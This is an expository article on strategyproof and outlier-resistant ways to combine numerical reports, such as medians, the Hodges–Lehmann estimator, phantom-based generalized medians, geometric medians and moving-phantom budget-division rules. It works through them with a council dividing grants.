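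*Statistical efficiency* measures how small a rule's expected squared error is relative to the best rule's when everybody reports honestly and the errors are random. It depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the mean is the best unbiased rule and scores 1. With five reports, the median scores 0.70, so its expected squared error is about 1.4 times the mean's.

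Strategyproofness concerns senders who want a result close to their own peak, rather than careless or malicious ones. A rule can be strategyproof even if its results are far from the truth.

### Six rules compared

The table adds one rule, the *Hodges–Lehmann estimator*, which dates from 1963. It averages every pair of reports and takes the median of these averages. If each report is also paired with itself, the council's five reports give 15 averages, and the middle one is 45. The efficiency figures are for five reports with normally distributed errors, and the breakdown points assume a scale with no upper or lower limit.

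| Rule | Honest result | If 90 becomes 9,000 | If 10 becomes −9,000 | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44 | 1,826 | −1,758 | 1/5 | 1 | No |
| Olympic mean | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2/5 | 0.88 | No |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 45 | 45 | 30 | 2/5 | 0.93 | No |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3/5 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lowest report | 10 | 10 | −9,000 | 1/5 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Always 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 | Depends on the truth | Yes |

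Adopting the lowest report is strategyproof, but a single mistaken report that is far too low makes the result far too low. The rule is also inaccurate. The lowest of five normal reports is on average more than one standard deviation below the truth, and its expected squared error is nine times that of the mean.

A council that always grants 40 pounds gives nobody a reason to lie, and no saboteur can move its decision. By the usual definition, this rule has the highest possible breakdown point. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, uses such a "stupid" rule to show that the definition needs a further requirement to be useful. Under one alternative that Oja considers, a rule has broken down once the range of results that the corrupt reports can produce no longer depends on the honest ones.

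The Olympic mean resists a single outlier and loses little accuracy, but the experiment at the University of Cyprus showed that it gives members nearly as much reason to exaggerate as the mean does.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator combines accuracy and resistance to outliers particularly well. In large groups with normal errors, its efficiency is 3/π, or about 0.95. If a share ε of the reports is corrupt, both reports are honest in a share (1 − ε)² of the pairs, and only the averages of those pairs are unaffected. Corrupt reports can move the median of the averages arbitrarily far once this share falls to one half, so the breakdown point is ε = 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent. These properties suit data from sources with no stake in the result. For example, *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) uses the two-sample version of the estimator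 to compare each trial center's measurements with a reference sample.

The council would have less reason to use the Hodges–Lehmann estimator. If the member who wants 70 writes 100, the result rises by 10 pounds, from 45 to 55, compared with a rise of 6 under the mean. Writing more than 100 would not raise it further. The estimator limits the effect of an exaggeration, as it does with any other outlier, but the member still benefits from exaggerating.

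### The limits of the breakdown point

Most familiar rules are *translation equivariant*, meaning that adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the result. Davies and Gather prove that in large groups no such rule can have a breakdown point above 1/2. Oja gives an argument for groups of even size. Suppose a saboteur either adds a million to the first two of four reports or subtracts a million from the other two. The second list is the first with a million subtracted from every report, so the two results differ by a million. At least one of them must therefore be at least half a million from the honest result, although the saboteur changed only half the reports. The same argument works for any amount.

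Finite phantoms can raise the breakdown point above this ceiling because they stay in place when the reports move. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) gives the example of taking the median of five reports and two phantoms at 0. This rule is strategyproof, and a saboteur must control four of the five reports to break it. If only three are absurdly high, the middle of the seven numbers is still an honest report or 0. However, the phantoms also pull the result toward 0, which lowers the council's grant from 30 to 20.

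On a bounded scale, the breakdown point no longer separates good rules from bad ones, since even the mean cannot leave the scale. A more useful measure is how far one bad slip can move the result. If the slip marked 10 becomes 100, the mean rises from 44 to 62, but the median rises from 30 to 70 because the council's reports have a gap between those values.

An outlier may also be an honest sender with unusual wishes. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who wants to minimise the total distance between the result and the senders' peaks, leaving out the z most distant senders. If the council leaves out two members, the best grant is 20 pounds, with a total distance of 20 pounds to the other three members' peaks. The median grant of 30 pounds has a total distance of 30 pounds.

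Deligkas and colleagues prove that the designer's task becomes harder as z grows if the rule must be strategyproof and cannot use chance. The median gives the best guarantee. When n is even, its total can be as much as n/(n − 2z) times the smallest possible total. With 100 senders, this factor is 1.25 if the designer leaves out 10 of them and 5 if the designer leaves out 40. If z is half the group or more, no such rule can guarantee any factor. The task becomes harder because a strategyproof rule cannot simply ignore the senders whom the designer would like to leave out.

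### Heavy tails and skewed data

In a large group of n reports, the variance of the median is about 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of the reports at their middle. If the reports are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, f is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is (π/2)·σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the mean. The median therefore needs about 157 reports to be as accurate as the mean of 100, and *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) describes this as squandering about 36 percent of the data.

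For other symmetric distributions, dividing the mean's variance by the median's gives 4f²σ². Extreme reports increase σ² and make the mean less accurate, while the median's accuracy depends on f, the density at the middle. The next table shows each rule's efficiency relative to the mean in large groups, so a figure above 1 means that the rule is more accurate than the mean. Student's *t* distributions resemble the normal but produce more extreme values, especially with fewer degrees of freedom. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak in the middle and heavy tails.

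| Distribution of reports | Median | Hodges–Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Student's *t*, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 1.50 |

*Robustness and Efficiency of Rosenbaum's Rank-based Estimator in Randomized Trials* (2021) gives the Hodges–Lehmann figures for every distribution except the uniform, using a version of the estimator that compares two groups. The median does worst when reports are spread evenly between two limits, and best when most are near the middle and a few are far away.

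In all these cases the distribution is symmetric, so its mean and median coincide. When the data are skewed, the two rules estimate different quantities. Suppose repair claims start at 20 pounds and the share of claims above x pounds is (20/x)³, an example of a *Pareto distribution*. The average claim is 30 pounds, but half of all claims are below 25.2. As reports accumulate, their median settles at 25.2 rather than 30. If the designer needs the average, for instance to budget for the total, the median is the wrong quantity to estimate.

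When the number of reports is odd and between 3 and 11, the median has a smaller expected squared distance from 30 than the mean, because occasional large claims make the mean of a small sample vary widely. From 13 reports on, the mean does better.

### Truthful estimation of a population mean

If senders want to influence the result, a designer cannot simply choose the most accurate rule for honest data. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, asked whether the median is the most accurate strategyproof estimate of a population's mean. In their model, each of n people holds a number drawn at random from the same unknown distribution and wants the estimate to be close to that number. The designer wants a small expected squared error. By Moulin's theorem, a strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and always stays within the range of the reports must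 be a generalized median, so the designer's task is to place n − 1 phantoms.

When the number of senders is even, the strategyproof versions of the median always take the lower or always take the upper of the two middle reports. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions, adding one fixed number to the set of reports, anywhere on the scale, and then taking the median is at least as accurate as either version. It is strictly more accurate if the distribution's density is positive everywhere. Freeman and colleagues use a rule of this kind, with the fixed report at the middle of the scale.

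The proof does not require knowing the distribution. Suppose the phantom lies at or below the true mean. If the result differs from the lower middle report, it lies above that report and no higher than the phantom, so it is closer to the true mean. If the phantom lies above the true mean, the same argument applies to the upper middle report. The two middle reports have the same expected squared error by symmetry, so the result's expected squared error is no larger than that of either one.

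If two senders' numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, always adopting the lower report gives a root-mean-square error of 28.9 relative to the true mean of 50. Adding a phantom at 50 reduces the error to 14.4, below the 20.4 for the mean of honest reports, because the phantom happens to equal the true mean. A phantom at 0 gives the same result as adopting the lower report. The advantage of a well-placed phantom also shrinks in large groups, where the two middle reports are usually close together. If the distribution has a known symmetric shape but its center could be anywhere, and n is odd, no strategyproof rule of this class has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

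Larger gains are possible when the distribution may be skewed but lies within known limits. Caragiannis and colleagues set the limits at 0 and 1 and consider each rule's squared error under its worst distribution as the group size goes to infinity. This error is 1/4 for the median and 1/16 for a generalized median with evenly spaced phantoms, which is the lowest any generalized median can achieve.

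The reason is that the result gives little information about the reports on either side of it. Suppose the result is x, and a share G of the phantoms lies at or below x. Since x is the median of the reports and phantoms combined, a share G of the reports must lie above it. The true mean is lowest when those reports are all just above x and the rest are at 0. The mean is then xG, which is x(1 − G) below the result. The true mean is highest when the reports above x are all at 1 and the rest are just below x. It is then (1 − x)G above the result. At x = 1/2, these two gaps are (1 − G)/2 and G/2, and the larger is at least 1/4 for any G. With evenly spaced phantoms, G equals x, so both gaps are x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4.

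The figure of 1/16 comes from a population that is half at 0 and half at 50 on the council's scale. The true mean is 25, but evenly spaced phantoms give 50, an error of a quarter of the scale before squaring. The worst population for the median is half at 0 and half at 100. The true mean is 50, but the median is 0 or 100, depending on which side sends one more slip, so the error is half the scale, or 1/4 when squared. Evenly spaced phantoms give exactly 50 for this population.

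The median's worst-case error is no better than that of a rule that ignores every report and always answers 50, since that rule never misses by more than half the scale. On milder data, the median can easily beat evenly spaced phantoms. If reports are normal with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the median of a large group is very close to 20, but evenly spaced phantoms give about 23.6 however many people report. But Caragiannis and colleagues compared the two rules on normal distributions cut off at the ends of the scale and found evenly spaced phantoms more accurate in most cases, particularly when the reports were widely spread.

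The figure of 1/16 also shows how much accuracy a designer may have to give up for strategyproofness. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a 1950 result of Hodges and Lehmann that the rule with the smallest worst-case error for honest reports averages them with √n phantoms, all at the middle of the scale. With 100 reports, this means adding ten phantoms at 50, and the typical error is at most about 4.5 points. This limit falls toward zero as the group grows, while the worst-case error of the best strategyproof rule stays at 25 points.

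Information about the population can reduce the loss. *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, 2020) studies senders who choose from a list of answers. If the designer knows the distribution of each sender's value, the paper gives an efficient method for finding the strategyproof estimate with the smallest expected squared error. This knowledge improved accuracy significantly in the paper's experiments.

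## Reports with several dimensions: coordinate-wise and geometric medians

Suppose the council must now set two grants, one for a school and one for a library, each between 0 and 100 pounds. A report is a pair of numbers, such as (70, 20) for 70 pounds to the school and 20 to the library. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each number separately. If only three members vote, and they report (70, 20), (20, 70) and (40, 40), the median is 40 for each grant, so the result is (40, 40).

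### Single peaks and separable preferences

The definition of single-peaked preferences does not carry over directly to two grants, because a result can move closer to the peak in one number and further from it in the other. *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1999) therefore requires a sender to prefer one result to another if the first lies between the second and the peak in every dimension. A member with peak (70, 20) must prefer (50, 30) to (40, 40), but may rank (40, 20) and (70, 60) either way.

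The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for all such preferences. As on a line, a misreport cannot move the median in either dimension closer to the member's peak or past it. In both dimensions, the result of an honest report therefore lies between the peak and any other result the member could obtain.

The argument fails for members who see the two grants as linked. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call preferences *separable* if a member's ranking of amounts for one grant never depends on the amount of the other. Suppose a member with peak (70, 70) wants the library to keep pace with the school. This member's loss is x² + y² − xy, where x and y are the school and library grants minus 70. The others report (30, 0) and (30, 100), so the school gets 30 whatever this member reports, and the library gets whatever this member asks for.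 An honest report leads to (30, 70) and a loss of 1,600. Asking for only 50 for the library leads to (30, 50) and reduces the loss to 1,200.

A more complex rule would not avoid this problem. Border and Jordan study rules that adopt any peak all senders share. They show that if preferences are separable, every strategyproof rule of this kind applies a separate one-dimensional rule to each dimension. If losses may also contain interaction terms such as xy, however small, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships.

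### Which rules are strategyproof in the plane

Many models assume *Euclidean* preferences, meaning that senders care only about the straight-line distance between the result and their peak. These preferences are separable along any perpendicular axes, so they give the designer no reason to favor one set of axes over another. A strategyproof rule also need not choose each coordinate separately, whichever axes are used. In a strategyproof example by Border and Jordan, one sender's report fixes the corner of a 45-degree wedge, and the result is the point of the wedge nearest the other sender's peak.

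That rule treats its two senders differently. In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984), Kim and Roush proved that every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule for the plane is a generalized coordinate-wise median along some pair of perpendicular axes. In *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) state that when n is odd, such a rule has n + 1 phantoms, as on a line, though each phantom is now a point. They also cite later results by Peters and others, which show that n − 1 phantoms remain if the rule must adopt any peak that everyone shares, and none if it must be efficient. The designer of an efficient rule for the plane can therefore choose only the axes, whereas an efficient rule on a line can still have n − 1 phantoms.

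*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* extends the characterization to any number of dimensions under two further conditions. Shifting every report by the same amount must shift the result by that amount, and no single sender may be able to move the result arbitrarily far. Under these conditions, an anonymous strategyproof rule that returns any peak that all senders share must use one set of axes and pick the value at a fixed rank along each. With five reports, for example, it could pick the median for the school and the second-lowest value for the library.

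### Results that every sender would reject

Kim and Roush found that efficiency is impossible for such rules in three or more dimensions. Suppose three members decide on three grants, measured in hundreds of pounds, and report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In every dimension, two of the three numbers are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This point lies outside the triangle that the reports form, and if the members were dividing a fixed budget, they would spend none of it. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) contrast the coordinate-wise median with the geometric median, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for these reports. If the members have Euclidean preferences, all three prefer the geometric median, because it is 0.82 from each peak, while the coordinate-wise median is 1 from each.

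The three members could get that result by all writing (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the coordinate-wise median is not group-strategyproof. With two dimensions and an odd number of senders it is efficient, so the members cannot all gain, but some of them can still gain by misreporting together. In the opening example, the members who want (70, 20) and (20, 70) can both write (45, 45), which makes (45, 45) the result. That is 35.4 pounds from each of their peaks, compared with 36.1 for (40, 40).

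Such deals can be hard to keep. In an example by Peleg and Sudhölter, three members vote on three projects. Each values a different project at 4 and the other two at −1 and −2. If they vote honestly, no project gets a majority. If they all agree to vote for every project, each gains 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. But two of them can then go back to voting honestly. The third member's project fails, so the two gain 3 each and the third loses 3. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that honest reporting is always *coalition-proof* under generalized coordinate-wise medians. Roughly, whenever a joint misreport benefits everyone involved, some smaller group can gain by breaking the deal, and that group's own agreement is stable.

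### The geometric median as a balance of pulls

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. Imagine that every report pulls the result straight toward itself with a force of exactly 1, however far away it is. The geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel. In the form Goel and Hann-Caruthers use, y is a geometric median of x₁, …, xₙ if and only if there are vectors u₁, …, uₙ such that

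u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = 0,

where uᵢ = (xᵢ − y)/‖xᵢ − y‖ for every report different from y, and uᵢ can be any vector of length at most 1 for a report equal to y. The double bars denote length. Without the division by length, the same condition would define the mean, under which a report pulls harder the further away it is.

On a line, every pull is +1 or −1, and the condition gives the ordinary median. With three reports in a plane, the pulls cancel at the point where they are 120 degrees apart, unless the triangle of reports has an angle of 120 degrees or more. In that case, the geometric median is the report at that corner.

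Because every pull has the same strength, a sender gains nothing by moving a report directly away from the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recall that a minority of colluding senders cannot move the result wherever they like. But a sender can change the direction of a pull. Suppose two members report (10, 20) and (90, 20), and a third has the peak (90, 40).

| Third member's report | Geometric median | Distance from (90, 40) |
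|---|---|---|
| (90, 40), honest | (84.5, 27.7) | 13.5 |
| (95.5, 52.3), twice as far in the same direction | (84.5, 27.7) | 13.5 |
| (85, 40) | (81.4, 30.8) | 12.6 |

The third member turns the pull slightly toward the library by asking for less for the school than they want. The school then gets about 3 pounds less and the library about 3 pounds more. The member prefers this because the result under honest reporting was 12.3 pounds short of their peak for the library and only 5.5 pounds short for the school.

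### How much a sender can gain

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule *α-strategyproof* if an honest report never leaves the outcome more than 1 + α times as far from the sender's peak as the best misreport would. A strategyproof rule has α = 0. In the example above, the distance under honesty is 1.07 times the distance under the misreport, so α would have to be at least 0.07. In their own three-sender example, where one report is extremely far away, the ratio approaches 2/√3, or about 1.15. They also prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large with more senders, so the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α.

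The result for large groups is more favorable. It assumes that the other senders' reports come independently from one smooth distribution. A single sender can then move the geometric median only within a small region around the point the others would choose. This region is roughly an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and its shape depends on how the other reports are spread. If the median moves slightly toward a report, the direction of that report's pull stays the same, but if it moves sideways, the pull turns and opposes the movement. When the other reports lie mostly along one line, the median therefore moves easily along that line and hardly at all across it, which makes the ellipse long and thin.

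An honest sender pulls straight toward their own peak. The best result they can reach is the point of the ellipse nearest the peak, and on a long, thin ellipse the honest pull may lead to a different point. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the resistance to movement with a matrix H, the second derivative of the average distance to the reports. They prove that, with high probability in a large enough group, the geometric median is α-strategyproof up to an arbitrarily small error, with

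α = the largest value of ‖x‖·‖Hx‖/(xᵀHx), minus 1.

The fraction equals 1/cos φ, where φ is the angle between x and Hx, so α depends on the largest angle by which H turns any vector. If resistance is the same in all directions, H turns no vector and α = 0. Otherwise, α is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and at most Λ − 1, where Λ is the greatest resistance divided by the least (the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest). In two dimensions, α equals the lower bound, which is 0.25 for Λ = 4 and about 4 for Λ = 100. The proof of the large-group theorem assumes at least five dimensions.

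A large α is not very alarming, because the ratio is high only for senders whose peaks lie in particular places just outside the region they can reach, where both distances are small. As the group grows, this region shrinks, and so does the number of pounds that anyone can gain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more concerned about a vicious circle. Strategic senders do best by shifting their reports toward the line along which the others already disagree. This flattens the reports further and strengthens everyone else's incentive to do the same, until the vote is almost entirely about the most polarized issue.

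Senders may also care more about some dimensions than others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues model such *skewed preferences* by multiplying each dimension by a weight before measuring distance. The geometric median does worst when senders give the greatest weight to the most polarized dimension. In two dimensions with Λ = 4, α rises from 0.25 to about 2.1 when a sender gives the polarized dimension three times the weight of the other.

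The *skewed geometric median* can counteract this by weakening the pulls along the polarized dimension. The clerk rescales the dimensions, takes the geometric median and reverses the scaling. By the paper's formula, α falls to zero when the resistance in each dimension is proportional to the square of the sender's weight for it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable scaling always exists and how to compute it. A single scaling also cannot suit senders whose weights differ. Rescaling affects the result because the geometric median depends on the units of each dimension. It does not depend on the direction of the axes, whereas the coordinate-wise median depends on the direction but not the units.

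### The cost in total distance

The geometric median has the smallest total distance to the reports by definition, so it is a benchmark for the strategyproof alternative, the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three members report (10, 20), (90, 20) and (50, 40). The geometric median is (50, 40), with a total distance of 89.4 pounds. The coordinate-wise median is (50, 20), with a total distance of 100 pounds, or 1.118 times as much.

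This is the worst case for three senders. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that for odd n in the plane, the ratio is at most

√2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1),

which is √5/2 ≈ 1.118 for three senders, 1.20 for five, and approaches √2 ≈ 1.41 in large groups. They also prove that no other anonymous strategyproof rule without an element of chance has a smaller worst-case ratio.

In m dimensions, the coordinate-wise median's total straight-line distance to the reports is at most √m times the smallest possible total, which the geometric median achieves. This bound is by Meir and has a short proof. The *city-block distance* between two points is the sum of their absolute differences in each dimension. It is at least the straight-line distance and at most √m times as long. The coordinate-wise median minimizes the total city-block distance, so its straight-line total is at most the geometric median's city-block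 total. That is in turn at most √m times the geometric median's straight-line total.

The true loss stays bounded as dimensions are added, even though the bound grows without limit. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, prove that the ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, in any number of dimensions, and give examples that approach this figure. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* adds that the coordinate-wise median has the best worst-case ratio of any anonymous strategyproof rule, for three or more senders and any number of dimensions. Rules that treat senders unequally can sometimes do better. With four senders and at least three dimensions, counting one sender's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio to 1.41, compared with at least 1.49 for the ordinary coordinate-wise median. This advantage disappears in large groups.

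Drawing the axes at random also reduces the loss. The rule stays strategyproof for every draw, as long as the draw does not depend on the reports. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) cites a result by Barak that the expected total distance in the plane is then at most 4/π ≈ 1.27 times the minimum. The argument for Meir's bound also gives this number, because a line segment of length 1 at a random angle has an average city-block length of 4/π.

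### Choosing what to vote on

A designer who knows something about the senders' peaks may do better by choosing the axes. In the opening example, the reports were (70, 20), (20, 70) and (40, 40). Suppose the council votes on the sum of the two grants and on their difference. The sums are 90, 90 and 80, with a median of 90. The differences are 50, −50 and 0, with a median of 0. The result is (45, 45) instead of (40, 40), and it is closer to the mean of the reports, (43.3, 43.3), which does not depend on the axes.

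Voting on the total and the difference amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, compare this to a 1974 reform that had the US Congress vote on overall spending before individual programs. They measure a sender's loss by the squared distance between the result and the sender's peak, so the mean of honest peaks would be the best result. Since using the mean gives senders a reason to exaggerate, they look for the axes that bring the coordinate-wise median closest to the mean of honest peaks in a very large group.

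In one of their examples, the peaks for each issue independently follow an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long upper tail. If the average peak is 30 pounds for each grant, separate votes give each grant 20.8 pounds. Voting on the total and the difference instead gives each grant 25.2 pounds. The sum of two independent peaks has a less lopsided distribution than either peak alone, so its median is closer to its mean. The difference between the two peaks has a symmetric distribution, so its median equals its mean.

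More generally, if peaks on the two issues are independent, then under weak conditions separate votes are not optimal. Separate votes are always at least 50 percent as efficient as the mean, meaning that their average squared loss is at most twice as large. If the peaks on both issues are independent and follow the same *log-concave* distribution, a broad class that includes the normal and the exponential, the 45-degree rotation is at least 88 percent as efficient as the mean.

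Rotating the axes can also make the result worse by moving it further from the mean. In an example from Gershkov and colleagues, put on the council's scale, the peaks for each grant are independently 0, 45 or 100, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. The mean is 43.5. Separate votes give 45 for each grant, but voting on the total and the difference gives 50. Whoever chooses the axes can use them to influence the result, as the designer of a scale can with evenly spaced phantoms.

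Rotating the axes also requires stronger assumptions about the senders' preferences. A member who cares more about the school than about the library may have preferences that are separable over the two grants but not over their total and difference. That member can then gain by misreporting in the rotated vote. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020), in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting*, give the exact condition for senders who measure distance in other ways. The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if and only if moving a result toward a sender's peak along one of the chosen axes, without passing the peak, never increases the result's distance from the peak as that sender measures it.

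## Dividing a budget: medians that add up to the total

When a council divides a fixed budget, the grants must add up to the total, but the coordinate-wise median does not ensure this. Suppose three members propose dividing a budget among a school, a library and a park in the shares (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Every project's median is ½, so the medians add up to 1½ times the budget. They can also add up to less than the budget. If each member wants to give everything to a different project, every median is 0.

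If each proposal adds up to the budget, the mean of the proposals does too. The medians also add up to the budget when there are only two projects and an odd number of members, because the member in the middle for one project is also in the middle for the other.

### Rescaling the medians

The simplest repair is to multiply all the medians by whatever factor makes them add up to the budget. In the example above, the factor is ⅔ and each project gets ⅓. Puppe and Rollmann credit this *rescaled median* to Klaus Nehring, and give an example with five voters to show that it is not strategyproof. Put in the council's terms, the members have 100 pounds to divide and the following peaks:

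| Member | School | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| **Median** | **10** | **10** | **60** |

The medians add up to 80, so the clerk multiplies them by 1.25 to get (12.5, 12.5, 75). This gives the park 15 pounds more than member 1 wants. If member 1 reports (35, 35, 30) instead, the park's median falls to 30 and the other two stay at 10. The medians then add up to 50, so the clerk doubles them to get (20, 20, 60), which is exactly what member 1 wants.

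The misreport works because rescaling makes each project's share depend on the medians of the other projects. When member 1 asks for less for the park, the park's median falls, so the scaling factor rises and the school and the library get more money. Puppe and Rollmann prove that honesty is still a Nash equilibrium when one member holds the median position on every project, because the true medians then add up to the budget without rescaling.

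### Phantoms that rise until the budget is spent

Freeman and colleagues found a way to correct the total that keeps the rule strategyproof. Instead of changing the medians afterwards, the clerk adds phantoms to each project's reports and moves the phantoms until the medians add up. For n members, a *moving-phantom rule* works as follows:

1. The designer chooses n + 1 phantoms and a schedule by which they rise continuously from 0 toward the whole budget. Some may rise faster than others, and the schedule is the same for every project.
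2. At each moment, the clerk takes the median of the n reports and the n + 1 phantoms for every project. At the start all phantoms are at 0 and outnumber the reports, so all the medians are 0.
3. As the phantoms rise, the medians rise or stay where they are. The clerk stops the phantoms when the medians add up to the budget, and those medians are the grants.

In symbols, with the budget equal to 1, project j receives

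aⱼ = median of f₀(t), …, fₙ(t) and the n reports for j,

where fₖ(t) is the position of phantom k at time t, and t is chosen so that the aⱼ add up to 1. A suitable moment always exists, because the sum of the medians rises without jumps from 0 to at least 1. If the sum stays at 1 for a while, every moment in that stretch gives the same grants.

In the rule that Freeman and colleagues call *Independent Markets*, the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t, …, nt. The gap t grows until the budget is spent, and any phantom that reaches the whole budget stops there. Suppose the three members with the proposals (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) have 30 pounds to divide. Each project has reports of 0, 15 and 15 and phantoms at 0, t, 2t and 3t. The median is the fourth of these seven numbers, which is 2t as long as 2t is at most 15. The three medians add up to 30 when t is 5, so each project gets 10 pounds, or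 ⅓ of the budget.

Suppose two members want to give all the money to project A and one wants to give it all to project B. The median is 2t for A and t for B. These add up to the whole budget when t is ⅓ of it, so the phantoms stop there. A gets ⅔ and B gets ⅓, in proportion to their support. With only two projects, Independent Markets is the median with evenly spaced phantoms.

### Why a misreport cannot help

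The schedule is fixed in advance, but the reports determine when the phantoms stop. The proof that a member can't gain by misreporting to change that moment assumes that members measure a result by its city-block distance from their peak, so a pound too much for the school bothers a member as much as a pound too little for the library.

Freeman and colleagues split the effect of a misreport into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where they stopped under honest reports. Each project then has an ordinary generalized median, so the misreport can only leave its grant alone or push it away from the member's peak. Suppose these pushes total 5 pounds, which makes the member 5 pounds worse off. The grants may now miss the budget by up to 5 pounds, so in the second step the phantoms rise or fall to correct the total. This moves every grant in the same direction or not at all, so the grants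 move by at most 5 pounds in total. Even if all of that movement is toward the member's peaks, it only makes up for the harm from the first step.

The member who wants 15 pounds each for the school and the library might report (30, 0, 0) to help the school. If the phantoms stayed at 0, 5, 10 and 15, the school and the park would stay at 10 but the library would drop to 5. The phantoms instead rise to 0, 6, 12 and 18, and the result is (12, 6, 12). The school gets 2 pounds more, but the member's distance from the result grows from 20 pounds to 24.

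Without the assumption about preferences, a member in the same example could gain from the lie. A member who minds a missing pound for the school more than three times as much as a misplaced pound elsewhere would prefer (12, 6, 12) to (10, 10, 10). Moving phantoms therefore protect against exaggeration only as far as members care roughly equally about all the projects.

### Markets and votes with credits

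The name Independent Markets comes from a second way to calculate the grants. Each project has an imaginary market in which the clerk sells x units of a good. Every member has one token to spend in each market, and spends all of it if the price per unit is below the share of the budget that the member wants for that project. Freeman and colleagues prove that the price at which each market clears is the median of the members' desired shares and phantoms at 0, 1/x, 2/x, …, n/x. The clerk chooses x so that the prices add up to 1, and each price is that project's share of the budget. With two supporters of A and one of B, the prices are 2/x and 1/x, which add up to 1 when x is 3.

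The markets have to be independent. In an older scheme by Eisenberg and Gale, each member has a single sum to spend across all the markets. Freeman and colleagues show that members can manipulate that scheme when there are three or more projects. If one member wants (0, ½, ½) and another wants (½, ½, 0), honest reports give each project ⅓. If the first member instead claims to want (0, 0, 1), the result is (¼, ¼, ½), and its distance from what that member really wants falls from ⅔ to ½.

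A simple vote among strategic members gives the same result as Independent Markets. Each member can spend up to one credit on each project, and the council divides the budget in proportion to the credits spent. Suppose three members want (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). In equilibrium, each spends a full credit on every project that gets less than they want and nothing on those that get more. The credits are (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which add up to (2, 2, 1), so the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Freeman and colleagues prove that this equilibrium result is unique and always matches Independent Markets. Their result extends the link that Renault and Trannoy found between strategic averaging and evenly spaced phantoms. With three or more projects, the plain mean can have several equilibria, some of them inefficient.

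### Proportional or efficient

A different schedule raises the phantoms one at a time, each moving from 0 to the top before the next one starts. Freeman and colleagues prove that the resulting rule minimizes the total city-block distance to the members' peaks. If several divisions tie, it picks the most even one. Ashish Goel and others had already shown that minimizing this total is strategyproof with suitable tie-breaking. The table compares this *welfare-maximizing rule* with the others on honest reports.

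| Reports | Mean | Rescaled median | Independent Markets | Welfare-maximizing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Two members want only A, one wants only B | ⅔, ⅓ | 1, 0 | ⅔, ⅓ | 1, 0 |
| The five members with 100 pounds | 23, 22.6, 54.4 | 12.5, 12.5, 75 | 20, 20, 60 | 20, 20, 60 |

In the last row, member 1 gets their peak under both moving-phantom rules by reporting honestly. In the second row, Independent Markets divides the budget proportionally, while the welfare-maximizing rule gives the majority everything.

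However, a proportional rule can choose a budget that every member likes less than another. Suppose three members have 90 pounds to divide among six projects, and each wants to give 30 pounds to each of three projects. The first member wants A, B and D, the second A, C and E, and the third B, C and F. Independent Markets gives 20 pounds each to A, B and C, which have two supporters each, and 10 pounds each to D, E and F, which have one each. Every member then sees 50 pounds spent as they wish. If the council instead gave 30 pounds each to A, B and C, every member would see 60 pounds spent as they wish, so all three would prefer it. Independent Markets treats each project separately, so it funds D on the first member's behalf even though A and B already serve that member well.

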